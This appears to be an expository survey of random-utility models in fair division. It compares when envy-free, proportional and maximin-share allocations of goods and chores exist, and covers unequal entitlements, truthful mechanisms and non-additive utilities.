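| Items | Proportional | Envy-free | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|
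| 3 | 62% | 23% | 100% |
| 4 | 82% | 32% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 53% | 100% |
| 6 | 99% | 93% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |

These percentages hold for independent uniform utilities. If the three people rank the items in the same order, an envy-free allocation exists in only 37 per cent of instances with six items and 62 per cent with seven.

Even the proofs behind the limits are uninformative for ten agents. For example, the counting argument that rules out envy-free allocations for 1,000 agents and 1,500 items does not rule them out for ten agents and 15 items. There are about $10^{13}$ ways to give five agents one item each and the other five two each. Each of these allocations is envy-free with probability at most $2^{-25}$, so the expected number of envy-free allocations is bounded only by about 300,000.

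The worst-case theorems, by contrast, hold at every size and for any additive utilities. For ten people and up to 15 items, an MMS allocation always exists. With more items, all ten can still get at least 7/9 of their maximin shares. No such theorem exists for envy-freeness or proportionality.

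## What changes when the agents or the items are no longer alike?

The symmetric model assumes that agents are alike, items are alike, entitlements are equal, and utilities are independent and additive. Researchers have dropped each of these assumptions in turn. Differences between agents matter least. Differences between items or entitlements mainly make proportionality harder to achieve, and non-additive utilities disrupt the ordering of the three notions.

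### Agents with different distributions

Suppose each agent $i$ draws her utilities from her own distribution $D_i$. Bai and Gölz assume that each $D_i$ is supported on an interval, and that its density there lies between two positive constants that are the same for all agents.

When agents have different utility distributions, round-robin is still envy-free with high probability once $m$ is of order $n \log n/\log\log n$. From Bea's point of view, the others still take items at random, whatever their distributions, so her chance of envying Ana is the same as if everybody had Bea's distribution.

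In the simulations by Bai and Gölz, however, almost none of round-robin's allocations were Pareto-optimal. The welfare-maximizing allocation is Pareto-optimal, but it favours agents who value everything highly. For example, if there are 900 items, Ana's utilities are uniform on $[0,1]$, and Bea's and Cleo's are uniform on $[½, 1]$, then Ana values an item most with probability 1/6 and receives about 150 items. She values her bundle at about 131 and each of the other two at about 159, so she envies both Bea and Cleo.

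To correct this, Bai and Gölz multiply each agent's utilities by a number $\beta_i$ and give each item to the agent with the highest $\beta_i u_i(g)$. This allocation is always Pareto-optimal because it maximizes a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, and any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise that sum. The multipliers are called equalizing if every agent has the same chance, $1/n$, of winning an item.

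An obvious choice is to scale everyone's utilities to the same total, but Bai and Gölz show that this can leave envy. In the example it does:

| Ana's multiplier | Items Ana wins | Ana's value for her own bundle and for Bea's | Bea's value for her own bundle and for Ana's | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 150 | 131 and 159 | 319 and 103 | Ana |
| 1.5 (equal totals) | 400 | 308 and 71 | 213 and 294 | Bea and Cleo |
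| 1.25 (equalizing) | 300 | 246 and 102 | 255 and 218 | nobody |

These are averages, and Cleo is in the same position as Bea.

Bai and Gölz use Sperner's lemma, a result about coloured triangles, to prove that equalizing multipliers always exist. Only the ratios between the multipliers matter, so we can scale them to add up to 1. For three agents, the possible choices then form a triangle. They colour each point by the agent who wins most often with those multipliers. On the side where Ana's multiplier is 0, she never wins, so no point there has her colour. The same is true of the other two agents and their sides.

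We now cut the triangle into many small triangles. By Sperner's lemma, at least one of them has corners of all three colours. Each agent wins most often at one of these corners, and so wins there with probability at least 1/3. As the cuts get finer, the three corners close in on a single point. The chances change continuously, so every agent's chance at that point is at least 1/3, and therefore exactly 1/3 because the three chances sum to 1. The argument works for any number of agents.

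Searching for this point directly would take exponential time. A faster algorithm finds all agents whose chance is below $1/n$, raises their multipliers by a small factor, and repeats. Each step increases their chances by only a limited amount, so no agent overshoots $1/n$ by much. In polynomial time, this brings every agent's chance as close to $1/n$ as required.

Once the chances are equal, the proof for the welfare-maximizing allocation still works, because on average an agent values the items she wins more than those she loses by a fixed margin. An envy-free and Pareto-optimal allocation therefore exists with high probability once $m$ is of order $n \log n$. In the simulations, this method needed many items. The maximum Nash welfare allocation achieved both properties with few items, but took too long to compute for large instances.

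Kurokawa and colleagues' maximin share theorem already allows agents to have different distributions. For proportionality, an agent's share depends only on her own utilities, so threshold matching can use a separate cutoff for each agent. Let $\mu_i$ be agent $i$'s mean after scaling her highest possible utility to 1. Her share is about $c\mu_i$, so she needs $\lceil c\mu_i \rceil$ items, and matching can give her that many items worth almost 1 each. A proportional allocation exists almost surely if the numbers of items needed add up to less than $m$, and almost never if they add up to more, apart from borderline cases where a share is close to a whole number.

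A mixture of agents can therefore do better than the more demanding agents alone. If everyone's utilities are uniform on $[⅔, 1]$, the first gap runs from $1.2n$ to $2n$ items. If half the agents instead have utilities uniform on $[0,1]$, the gap ends at $1.5n$, because those agents are content with one item each, which leaves two for each of the others.

### Items with different distributions

Differences between items are more damaging. Suksompong gives an example with $n$ items in which everyone's utilities lie in $[0.9, 1]$ for half of the items and in $[0, 0.1]$ for the other half. Every agent's proportional share is at least 0.45. At least half of the agents get no high-value item, so each of them would need at least five low-value ones. There is at most one low-value item per such agent, so no allocation is proportional, whatever utilities are drawn.

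The average utility in this example is about 0.5, and there are no gaps when all items are alike with that mean. But if utilities are uniform within each interval, proportional allocations almost never exist from $n$ up to about $1.82n$ items. They exist between about $1.82n$ and $2.2n$, since at $2n$ everyone can have a valuable item. They then fail to exist until about $3.56n$, because there are too few valuable items for everyone to have two, and the agents with only one would need more low-value items than there are.

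The maximin share falls when valuable items are scarce. With $n$ items it is at most 0.1, and giving everyone one item still produces an MMS allocation. With 1,000 agents and 1,500 items, proportional shares are about 0.75, but the maximin share is much lower. In any split, at least 250 bundles contain no valuable item, and the 750 low-value items are worth about 37.5 in total, so an agent's maximin share is at most about 0.15. An allocation can give 750 agents a valuable item each and the other 250 agents three low-value items each. Matching can give each of those 250 agents three items worth almost 0.3 to them, so an MMS allocation almost certainly exists.

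This does not settle the question for all mixtures of items. The matched draft of Kurokawa and colleagues relies on independent random rankings, which agents do not have when they all prefer the same half of the items. The worst-case theorems of November 2026 still apply, and they guarantee each agent a fraction of her maximin share that tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

Kale and colleagues study envy-freeness and proportionality when every item $j$ has its own distribution and all agents draw their utilities for $j$ from it. They obtain three main existence results:

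- When $m$ is at least a large enough multiple of $n \log m$, the welfare-maximizing allocation is envy-free with high probability.
- When $m$ is a multiple of $n$ and at least $5n$, an envy-free allocation exists with high probability. For identical items, $2n$ is enough.
- When $m$ is between $n$ and $2n$ and every item has a mean of at most 1/2, a proportional allocation exists with high probability.

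The last two results seem to contradict Suksompong's example, since halving all of its utilities brings every mean below 1/2 and still leaves no proportional allocation. The conflict arises because Kale and colleagues use matchings with cutoffs just below 1, so their proofs need every item to have some chance of being worth nearly 1 to an agent. Their formal condition doesn't ensure this, because it bounds each density only where it is positive. Read literally, it would allow items that are always worth at most 0.1.

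The result for $5n$ items also fails for such items. There are $2.5n$ valuable items and $2.5n$ cheap ones. If nobody gets more than three valuable items, the agents are together at least $0.5n$ valuable items short of having three each. For each valuable item she is short, an agent needs at least seven cheap ones to avoid envying someone with three valuable ones. That takes at least $3.5n$ cheap items, more than exist. If somebody gets four or more valuable items, the shortage is worse.

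The number of items needed for envy-freeness grows at the same rate, but with a much larger constant. In Suksompong's example, the winner of a valuable item values it at about 1 and the others value it at about 0.95, an advantage of only 0.05. For 1,000 agents, a normal approximation suggests that the welfare-maximizing allocation needs about 9,600 items per agent to be envy-free, compared with about 130 if all utilities are uniform on $[0,1]$.

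Reading all $n$ utilities for each item is slow when there are millions of items. Kale and colleagues ask only a few randomly chosen agents about each item and give it to whichever of them values it most. Asking on the order of $(\log m)^2$ agents is enough for envy-freeness with high probability if all means stay below a constant less than 1. In their simulations with 100 agents, asking 23 agents about each item produced nearly as little envy as asking all of them, once there were enough items.

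### Unequal entitlements

Heirs, business partners or communities of different sizes may have unequal claims. Let agent $i$ have weight $w_i$, and let $W$ be the sum of all weights. A weighted proportional allocation gives each agent $i$ at least the fraction $w_i/W$ of her utility for all the items.

For bounded ratios between the weights and a PDF-bounded distribution, Manurangsi and colleagues prove that such an allocation exists with high probability if $m$ exceeds

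$$\frac{n}{1-\mu}$$

by any fixed percentage. For uniform utilities this is $2n$ items, compared with $n$ when all claims are equal.

The proof works by counting the items each agent needs. Agent $i$'s share is about $m\mu w_i/W$, and matching can give her items worth almost 1 each, so she needs that many items, rounded up. The shares add up to $m\mu$, and rounding adds less than one item per agent. The agents therefore need fewer than $m\mu + n$ items in total, and $m\mu + n$ is at most $m$ when $m \ge n/(1-\mu)$.

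The bound cannot be lowered for all weights at once, because a few agents may hold nearly all the entitlement. Together they need nearly $m\mu$ items, and everyone else still needs one item each, however small their entitlement. Suppose 100 agents share 90 per cent of the entitlement equally, 900 agents share the other 10 per cent, and utilities are uniform. With 1,500 items, each of the 100 has a share of about 6.75 and needs at least seven items. Adding one item for each of the 900 brings the total to 1,600, which is more than there are. With 2,000 items, giving ten to each of the 100 and one to each of the 900 takes 1,900, so a weighted proportional allocation almost certainly exists.

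Manurangsi and colleagues call this threshold sharp, but the lower bound holds only for suitably chosen weights. With equal weights and $\mu \le 1/2$, $n$ items are enough. Their construction for uniform utilities uses weights that differ by a factor of up to 800 to rule out allocations up to 10 per cent below the threshold.

The maximin share also has a weighted version. Agent $i$ splits the items into one bundle for each agent and judges each bundle relative to its owner's weight:

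$$\max_{(S_1,\dots,S_n)} \min_j \frac{w_i}{w_j}\,u_i(S_j).$$

In any split, some bundle is worth at most its owner's proportional fraction of the total, so the weighted maximin share never exceeds the weighted proportional share. In the example with 1,500 items, it is far lower for the 100 large claimants. Each of the 900 small bundles must contain an item, and even the 900 items a large claimant likes least are worth about 270 to her. The 100 large bundles are then worth at most about 480 in total, so her weighted maximin share is at most about 4.8, while her proportional share is 6.75. Matching can give each large claimant six items worth at least 0.9 each and everybody else one item, so that everyone receives at least their weighted maximin share. Bai and Gölz note that Farhadi and colleagues studied weighted maximin shares in 2019 for random utilities, with a different distribution for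 each agent.

Weighted envy-freeness requires $u_i(A_i)/w_i \ge u_i(A_j)/w_j$ for every pair of agents. Manurangsi and colleagues achieve it with weighted round-robin, in which the next pick goes to the agent with the fewest picks relative to her weight. If the ratio between the largest and smallest weights stays bounded, the resulting allocation is weighted envy-free with high probability once $m$ is of order $n \log n/\log\log n$, the same order as with equal weights.

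For two agents, the number of items needed grows like $\sqrt r$ as the ratio $r$ between their weights grows. Suppose Bea has 10,000 times Ana's weight and utilities are uniform. Ana must get at least one item, and Bea can give up only about one ten-thousandth of her total utility. With $m$ items, Bea's least favourite is worth about $1/m$ to her, and she can give up about $m/(2r)$. These are equal at $m = \sqrt{2r}$, or about 141 items, compared with about 10,000 if Ana received a random item. A fair allocation exists with probability of about 63 per cent at 141 items and about 99 per cent at 300.

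### Correlated tastes and agents who misreport

Suksompong's example also illustrates correlation. If a coin toss decides whether each item has high or low value, all items have the same distribution, but agents' utilities for an item rise and fall together. With $n$ items, this correlation is enough to prevent proportionality.

With more items, envy-free allocations exist even so. Garg, Narayan and Shen (2025), in *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division*, allow any correlation between agents' utilities for the same item, as long as different items are independent. They also allow discrete utilities and different distributions for different agents. They require that every agent's mean $\mu_i$ stay above a positive constant and that every two agents disagree enough:

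$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{u_i}{\mu_i} - \frac{u_k}{\mu_k}\right| \ge \delta > 0.$$

Under these conditions, an envy-free allocation exists with high probability once $m$ is of order $n \log n$. The second condition rules out two agents with identical tastes, who would avoid envy only if they valued their two bundles equally.

Garg and colleagues also address the problem that agents can gain by lying under the earlier methods. Under the welfare-maximizing rule, an agent can report a utility of 1 for everything. In round-robin, an agent whose favourite item interests nobody else can first take an item that others want and pick the favourite later.

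Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis (2016), in *On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations*, prove that, for two agents and four or more items, no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee each agent more than half of her maximin share in the worst case. For four or five items, the best such rule lets one agent take her favourite item and gives the other agent the rest.

Random utilities make the problem easier. Amanatidis and colleagues analyze a rule that gives each item independently to a random agent. Agents cannot gain by lying about their utilities, since the rule ignores reports. For any fixed fraction $\rho < 1$, every agent gets at least $\rho$ times her proportional share with probability $1 - O(n^2/m)$, provided the mean utilities do not shrink to zero. Utilities may be correlated across agents in any way, because each agent's result depends only on her own utilities and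 the lottery.

With ten agents, 10,000 items and uniform utilities, each agent's proportional share is about 500, and the value of her random bundle has a standard deviation of about 17. All ten agents get at least 90 per cent of their shares in about 98 per cent of draws. But each agent gets less than her full share about half the time, so the allocation is proportional in fewer than one draw in a thousand.

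Garg and colleagues tilt this lottery towards the agents' tastes.

1. Scale each agent's reported utilities to add up to 1 and treat the results as her bids $b_{ij}$. A floor and a ceiling exclude extreme bids.
2. Give her a chance of winning item $j$ that rises with $\log b_{ij}$. An imaginary extra agent takes up whatever probability remains for the item, and all the real agents share that part equally.
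3. Draw a separate lottery for each item.

The imaginary agent makes each agent's best bid independent of what the others do. An agent with scaled utilities $v_{ij}$ maximizes $\sum_j v_{ij}\log b_{ij}$ with bids that add up to 1, and the solution is $b_{ij} = v_{ij}$. For example, if she values two items at 0.8 and 0.2, honest bids give a sum of $-0.50$, and exaggerated bids of 0.9 and 0.1 give $-0.54$. Honest bids maximize the expected value of her bundle, although she may still regret them after seeing a particular draw.

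The logarithm also controls envy. Apart from the floor on bids, the amount by which agent $i$ expects to value her own bundle above agent $k$'s is proportional to

$$\sum_j v_{ij} \log \frac{v_{ij}}{v_{kj}}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two agents have the same scaled utilities. By the Chernoff and union bounds, the lottery rarely reverses this advantage.

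Truthfulness requires many items. For uniform utilities, an agent expects to value her own bundle only about 10 per cent more than anyone else's. With 1,000 agents, a normal approximation gives a requirement of about 7,000 items per agent, whereas round-robin usually works with ten or fewer. The proof requires far more, about 2.3 million times $n \ln n$ items in total.

The method also works with unequal entitlements. The result of Garg and colleagues requires on the order of $\rho \log n$ items, where $\rho$ is the largest ratio of the total weight $W$ to an agent's weight $w_i$. The ratio between agents' weights can therefore grow with $n$. For example, if one agent is entitled to half of everything and the others share the rest equally, $\rho$ is about $2n$ and the requirement is still of order $n \log n$.

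### Utilities that do not add up

When utilities are not additive, the values of individual items do not determine the value of a bundle, which may depend on how its items work together. Drawing a value independently for every bundle would ignore that similar bundles usually have similar values. Benadè and colleagues therefore introduced the random renaming model. Each agent starts with an arbitrary valuation of all bundles, which an adversary may choose, and then shuffles the names of the items at random, independently of the other agents. The shuffle preserves the structure of each agent's preferences but randomizes which items fill which places in it.

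Envy-freeness then requires that $n$ divide $m$, because if every agent cares only about how many items she gets, renaming changes nothing and any unequal division causes envy.

Benadè and colleagues proved that envy-free allocations almost surely exist for two agents and an even number of items, as the number of items grows. For more agents, they needed each agent's preferences over bundles to respect some ranking of the single items. In October 2026, Manurangsi removed this restriction. For any $n \ge 3$ and any starting valuations, the probability that no envy-free allocation exists is at most of order

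$$\frac{n^2}{m^{1/180}}$$

when $n$ divides $m$, and this tends to zero for any fixed number of agents.

Suppose every agent gets $q = m/n$ items, and call the small fraction $\alpha$ of $q$-item bundles that an agent values most her top bundles. Manurangsi counts the allocations in which, for every agent, her own bundle is one of her top bundles and no other agent's bundle is. These allocations are envy-free, and the proof shows that their number is rarely far from its average.

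A given bundle is one of an agent's top bundles with probability $\alpha$. An allocation qualifies if every agent gets one of their top bundles. Manurangsi shows that, whatever the valuation, two bundles with no items in common are rarely both top bundles, so a fixed allocation qualifies with probability about $\alpha^n$. He then shows that two allocations qualify almost independently if their bundles overlap by about the typical amount, so he counts only allocations from a large family in which every pair does. With high probability, the number that qualify is close to its average and therefore not zero.

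The exponent is far from practical, since for three agents the proof gives no information until there are more than $10^{491}$ items. Manurangsi did not try to improve the exponent, and for a growing number of agents his theorem requires $m$ to grow faster than $n^{360}$. Avoiding the known obstacle, in which two agents want the same single item, requires only that $m$ grow faster than $n^2$.

Manurangsi's overview of earlier work mentions a study of EFX in the random renaming model, but none of proportionality or the maximin share. In full generality, both can fail where envy-freeness succeeds. Take two agents and an even number of items. Each agent has one particular split of the items into two halves. She values a bundle at 1 if it contains either half, and at 0 otherwise. Her maximin share is 1, since she can make that split herself. Her proportional share is ½, but she still needs a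 bundle worth 1 to reach it.

Both agents can get a bundle worth 1 only if their splits are the same. After random renaming, the splits match with probability 1 in 126 for ten items and 1 in 92,378 for twenty, so an MMS or proportional allocation almost never exists. An envy-free allocation almost always does, because if the items are split into halves in a way that matches neither agent's own split, both agents value both bundles at zero.

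## Is the comparison the same when the items are chores?

Chores are items nobody wants, such as teaching duties, night shifts and household tasks. Each agent $i$ now has a disutility $d_i(g) \ge 0$ for each chore $g$, disutilities are additive, and every chore must go to somebody. In the random model, each disutility is drawn independently from one distribution on $[0,1]$. Envy-freeness is still the strictest of the three notions and the maximin share the weakest, but proportionality now requires only a few chores, however many agents there are.

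### The definitions for disutilities

An allocation of chores is envy-free if $d_i(A_i) \le d_i(A_j)$ for all agents $i$ and $j$, and proportional if $d_i(A_i) \le d_i(M)/n$ for every agent. For the maximin share, an agent again splits the items into $n$ bundles and receives the worst one, which is now the bundle with the highest disutility:

$$\mathrm{MMS}_i = \min_{(S_1,\dots,S_n)} \; \max_k \; d_i(S_k).$$

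An MMS allocation gives every agent at most this much disutility.

Both implications still hold, by the same arguments as for goods with the inequalities reversed. In particular, the worst bundle of any split costs an agent at least her proportional share. It also costs at least as much as her worst single chore, because some bundle has to contain that chore. *Almost (Weighted) Proportional Allocations for Indivisible Chores* (2021) combines the two bounds:

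$$\mathrm{MMS}_i \ge \max\left\{\max_g d_i(g),\; \frac{d_i(M)}{n}\right\}.$$

As with goods, an allocation that gives every agent her maximin share need not be proportional, and a proportional allocation need not be envy-free. With one chore and two agents, whoever gets the chore envies the other and bears more than half of the total burden, but no more than her maximin share. With three agents, one who bears exactly a third of the total burden has her proportional share but envies any agent who has no chores.

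### Proportionality with a handful of chores

With 1,000 agents and 20 items, at least 980 agents get nothing. Those agents fall short of their proportional shares if the items are goods. If the items are chores, they are the best off, and only the 20 or fewer agents who take a chore can have a complaint.

If disutilities are uniform, an agent's total for the 20 chores is about 10, so her proportional share is about 0.01, and she can take a chore only if her disutility for it is at most about that. Most agents have no such chore. But each chore needs just one taker, and on average 9.5 of the 1,000 agents can accept a given chore. The chance that nobody can accept it is about $e^{-9.5}$, or 1 in 13,000, so all 20 chores have a taker in about 99.9 per cent of draws.

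With more agents, each share shrinks, but there are proportionally more agents who might accept a chore. The average number of possible takers stays at about $(m-1)/2$, and the chances barely depend on $n$:

| Chores | Average number of agents who can take a given chore | Chance that a proportional allocation exists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 15% |
| 5 | 2 | 48% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 90% |
| 20 | 9.5 | 99.9% |

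These are estimates for large $n$. In their paper on chores, Manurangsi and Suksompong prove more generally that, for any PDF-bounded distribution, a proportional allocation exists with high probability if $m = \omega(1)$, meaning that the number of chores grows without bound as $n$ grows, however slowly. No condition on the mean is necessary.

The theorem fails if $m$ stays constant. An agent's proportional share is at most $m/n$, so if everyone's disutility for the first chore is greater than that, nobody can take it without exceeding their share. This happens with probability at least $e^{-2\beta m}$ when $m \le n/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the upper bound on the density. For five chores and uniform disutilities, the bound is 1 in 22,000, while the true failure rate is about one half. The bound is still enough to show that the condition on $m$ is tight, since any positive constant would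 do.

An agent's links depend on each other, because her share, and so her list of acceptable chores, depends on all her disutilities. Manurangsi and Suksompong avoid this difficulty in the existence proof by linking each agent only to the chore she minds least, and only if its disutility is no more than her share. Each agent then has at most one link, so a matching that covers every chore exists exactly when every chore has a link.

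This works until $m$ reaches the order of $n/\log n$. With 1,000 agents and 500 chores, each chore is the favourite of two agents on average, and about 68 chores are nobody's favourite. The proof therefore divides the chores into groups and matches each group to agents separately. With five groups of 100, an average of ten agents prefer each chore to the others in its group, and every chore has at least one such agent in about 98 per cent of draws. An agent may receive chores from several groups, but she bears at most her share of each group, and these shares add up to her share of all the chores.

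Gagushin and colleagues extend their fractional method to chores by comparing each agent's scaled disutilities with the harmonic mean over all agents. For uniform disutilities, they obtain proportional allocations when $m$ is at least a constant multiple of $n$. They say this matches the best known guarantee up to constant factors, which is true for goods but not for chores. Rounding a fractional division can give an agent a whole extra chore, adding up to about $2/m$ of her total disutility, while her proportional share is only $1/n$ of that total.

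### Envy-freeness from $2n$ chores

Leaving agents empty-handed does not help with envy-freeness, because anyone who holds a chore envies an agent who holds none. An envy-free allocation therefore still needs at least $n$ items. With exactly $n$ chores, each agent must get her favourite, which is again possible with probability $n!/n^n$.

Slightly more than $n$ chores are not enough either. A chore is a repeated favourite if it is the one that at least two agents mind least. It cannot be anyone's only chore, because another agent who minds it least would envy the holder. If there are $m$ chores and every agent gets at least one, then at least $2n - m$ agents get exactly one, so at most $2(m-n)$ chores are in larger bundles. An envy-free allocation can therefore exist only if there are at most $2(m-n)$ repeated favourites.

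With 1,000 agents and 1,050 chores, there are about 259 repeated favourites on average, and only 100 are permissible. The probability that the number falls so low is below 1 per cent. In general, Manurangsi and Suksompong show that an envy-free allocation almost surely does not exist if $m \le (\nu - \varepsilon)n$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, where $\nu \approx 1.1256$ solves

$$\nu\left(1 - e^{-1/\nu}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\nu}\right)\right) = 2(\nu - 1).$$

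This result does not require a PDF-bounded distribution, only one that puts no positive probability on any single value.

For chores with PDF-bounded distributions, an envy-free allocation exists with high probability for every $m \ge 2n$. Manurangsi and Suksompong prove this in three cases. For goods, the same bound holds when $n$ divides $m$, but otherwise on the order of $n \log n/\log\log n$ items are needed.

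When $m$ is at least a large constant times $n \log n$, each chore goes to the agent who minds it least. With uniform disutilities, an agent's own chores have an average disutility of about $1/n$ to her, and other agents' chores about $1/2$. For goods, the corresponding values are nearly 1 and $1/2$, which differ by a much smaller factor. By a rough estimate, with 1,000 agents this rule usually avoids envy at 15 chores per agent, while goods require about 130 per agent.

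When the number of items is a multiple of $n$ and everyone gets $r$ items, a chore with disutility $d$ can be treated as a good with utility $1-d$. An agent's utility for each bundle is then $r$ minus its disutility, so her comparisons do not change. The matching algorithm for goods therefore works without modification.

**Any other number.** The algorithm first divides $\lfloor m/n \rfloor \cdot n$ chores by the same matching method. Most agents can then take on a little more cost without envying anyone. With 1,000 agents and 2,000 chores, a matching with a cutoff of 0.011 gives an agent two chores that cost her about 0.011 together. The least costly of the other 999 pairs costs her about 0.04, so she can take a third chore that costs her 0.01 and still envy no one. For each remaining chore, about ten agents have a cost that low. So if there are 2,500 chores, the last 500 can go to such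 agents.

Agents have the same slack with goods, but it doesn't help. If Ana receives an extra good, every other agent's utility for her bundle rises by about $1/2$ on average, far more than their slack. If she receives an extra chore, her bundle becomes less attractive to everyone else, so only her own slack matters.

The proof shows that with high probability at least half of the agents have enough slack to take two more low-disutility chores each. Fewer than $n$ chores are left over, so these agents can take them all with at most two each, and a matching assigns them.

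### Counting allocations of chores

The counting obstacle to envy-freeness is much weaker for chores. With 1,000 agents, 1,500 goods and uniform utilities, the expected number of envy-free allocations is below $e^{-162{,}000}$. If the items are 1,500 chores instead, 500 agents can receive one chore each and the others two each. An agent then avoids envy if her bundle's disutility is no higher than that of any other bundle. The chance of this is about $1/500$ for an agent with one chore and about $1/500^2$ for an agent with two, since both of her chores must have very low disutility. A fixed allocation of this kind is therefore envy-free with probability of about $500^{-1500}$, or $e^{-9{,}300}$. There are about $e^{9{,}800}$ such allocations, so the expected number of envy-free ones is large.

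The expected number is therefore about $e^{490}$. As with goods, a large expected number does not prove existence. But for each agent, the obstacle that grew exponentially with $n$ for goods grows only as a power of $n$ for chores, because one bundle with almost no disutility is better than all the others at once. The same count rules out envy-free allocations of up to about $1.3n$ uniform chores, slightly more than the argument about favourites does. It is not known whether they exist between $1.3n$ and $2n$, and Manurangsi and Suksompong leave open whether the factor of 2 can be lowered.

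### When every chore costs something

All the existence results for chores depend on disutilities being able to fall close to 0. A PDF-bounded density is positive near 0, so every agent has almost no disutility for some chores. If disutilities are instead uniform on $[0.4, 0.6]$, Suksompong's example for goods, a proportional allocation may not exist. With 1,000 agents and 20 chores, it never does, because no agent's proportional share exceeds 0.012 and no chore has a disutility below 0.4.

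More generally, let $a$ be the lowest possible disutility and $\mu$ the mean, and write $c = m/n$ as before. Some agent gets at least $k = \lceil c \rceil$ chores, which cost her at least $ka$, while shares are close to $c\mu$. A proportional allocation therefore almost never exists when

$$k - 1 < c < \frac{ka}{\mu}.$$

On $[0.4, 0.6]$, this gives gaps below $0.8n$ chores, from $n$ to $1.6n$, from $2n$ to $2.4n$, and from $3n$ to $3.2n$. At fixed ratios $c$ outside the gaps, threshold matching with a cutoff just above $a$ gives a proportional allocation. The gaps depend on how close the mean is to the highest possible value for goods and to the lowest for chores, so the density $1/2 + x$ has a gap for goods but none for chores.

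The same caution applies to chores of different kinds. Kale and colleagues let each chore have its own distribution and state that an envy-free allocation exists with high probability for $m \ge 5n$, whether or not $n$ divides $m$. Their proof uses chores with disutilities close to 0. If half the chores always have disutility at least 0.9 and the other half at most 0.1, no envy-free allocation of $5n$ chores exists, for the same reason as with goods. With more chores, on the order of $n \log m$, they show that giving each chore to whoever minds it least is enough for envy-freeness.

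### The maximin share and EFX

With at most $n$ chores, any allocation that gives each agent at most one is an MMS allocation, because no single chore is worse for an agent than her maximin share. With more than $n$ chores and a PDF-bounded distribution, the proportionality theorem applies, and every proportional allocation is an MMS allocation. So, as Manurangsi and Suksompong point out, an MMS allocation exists with high probability for every number of chores.

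Their argument doesn't cover the gaps, but MMS allocations can exist there too. Suppose there are 1,000 agents and 1,200 chores, with disutilities uniform on $[0.4, 0.6]$. Some agent gets at least two chores, with a total disutility of at least 0.8, but no proportional share exceeds 0.72, so no allocation is proportional. An agent's best split pairs up her 400 least unpleasant chores, so her maximin share is about 0.87. If 200 agents in turn take the two remaining chores they mind least, each has a disutility only slightly above 0.8. The other 800 agents get one chore each, with a disutility of at most 0.6.

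Random draws avoid the worst case for chores, as they do for goods. *Approximation Algorithms for Max-Min Share Allocations of Indivisible Chores and Goods* (2016) was the first study of the maximin share (MMS) for chores and showed that an MMS allocation need not exist. In their 2025 overview, Gagushin and colleagues report that an allocation always exists in which nobody bears more than $13/11$ of her maximin share, and that no guarantee below $44/43$ is possible.

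An allocation of chores is EFX if removing any one chore from an envious agent's own bundle would end her envy. Such allocations always exist for $m \le 2n$, and for larger $m$ the envy-freeness theorem implies that they exist with high probability. He and Tao proved in 2026 that some instances have no EFX allocation even when disutilities are additive, according to *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Constant-Factor EFX Allocations of Chores* (2026).

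For PDF-bounded distributions and large $n$, the results compare as follows:

| Notion | Goods | Chores |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | likely from $2n$ if $n$ divides $m$, otherwise from the order of $n\log n/\log\log n$ | likely from $2n$, unlikely up to about $1.13n$ |
| Proportional | likely from $n$ if $\mu \le 1/2$, with gaps if $\mu$ is larger | likely once $m$ grows with $n$ |
| MMS | likely for every $m$ | likely for every $m$ |

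The theorems for chores hold whether or not $n$ divides $m$, but only because some chores have almost no disutility. If all chores had the same disutility, an envy-free allocation would exist only when $n$ divides $m$. Manurangsi's theorem for random renaming also covers chores, and it still requires $n$ to divide $m$.
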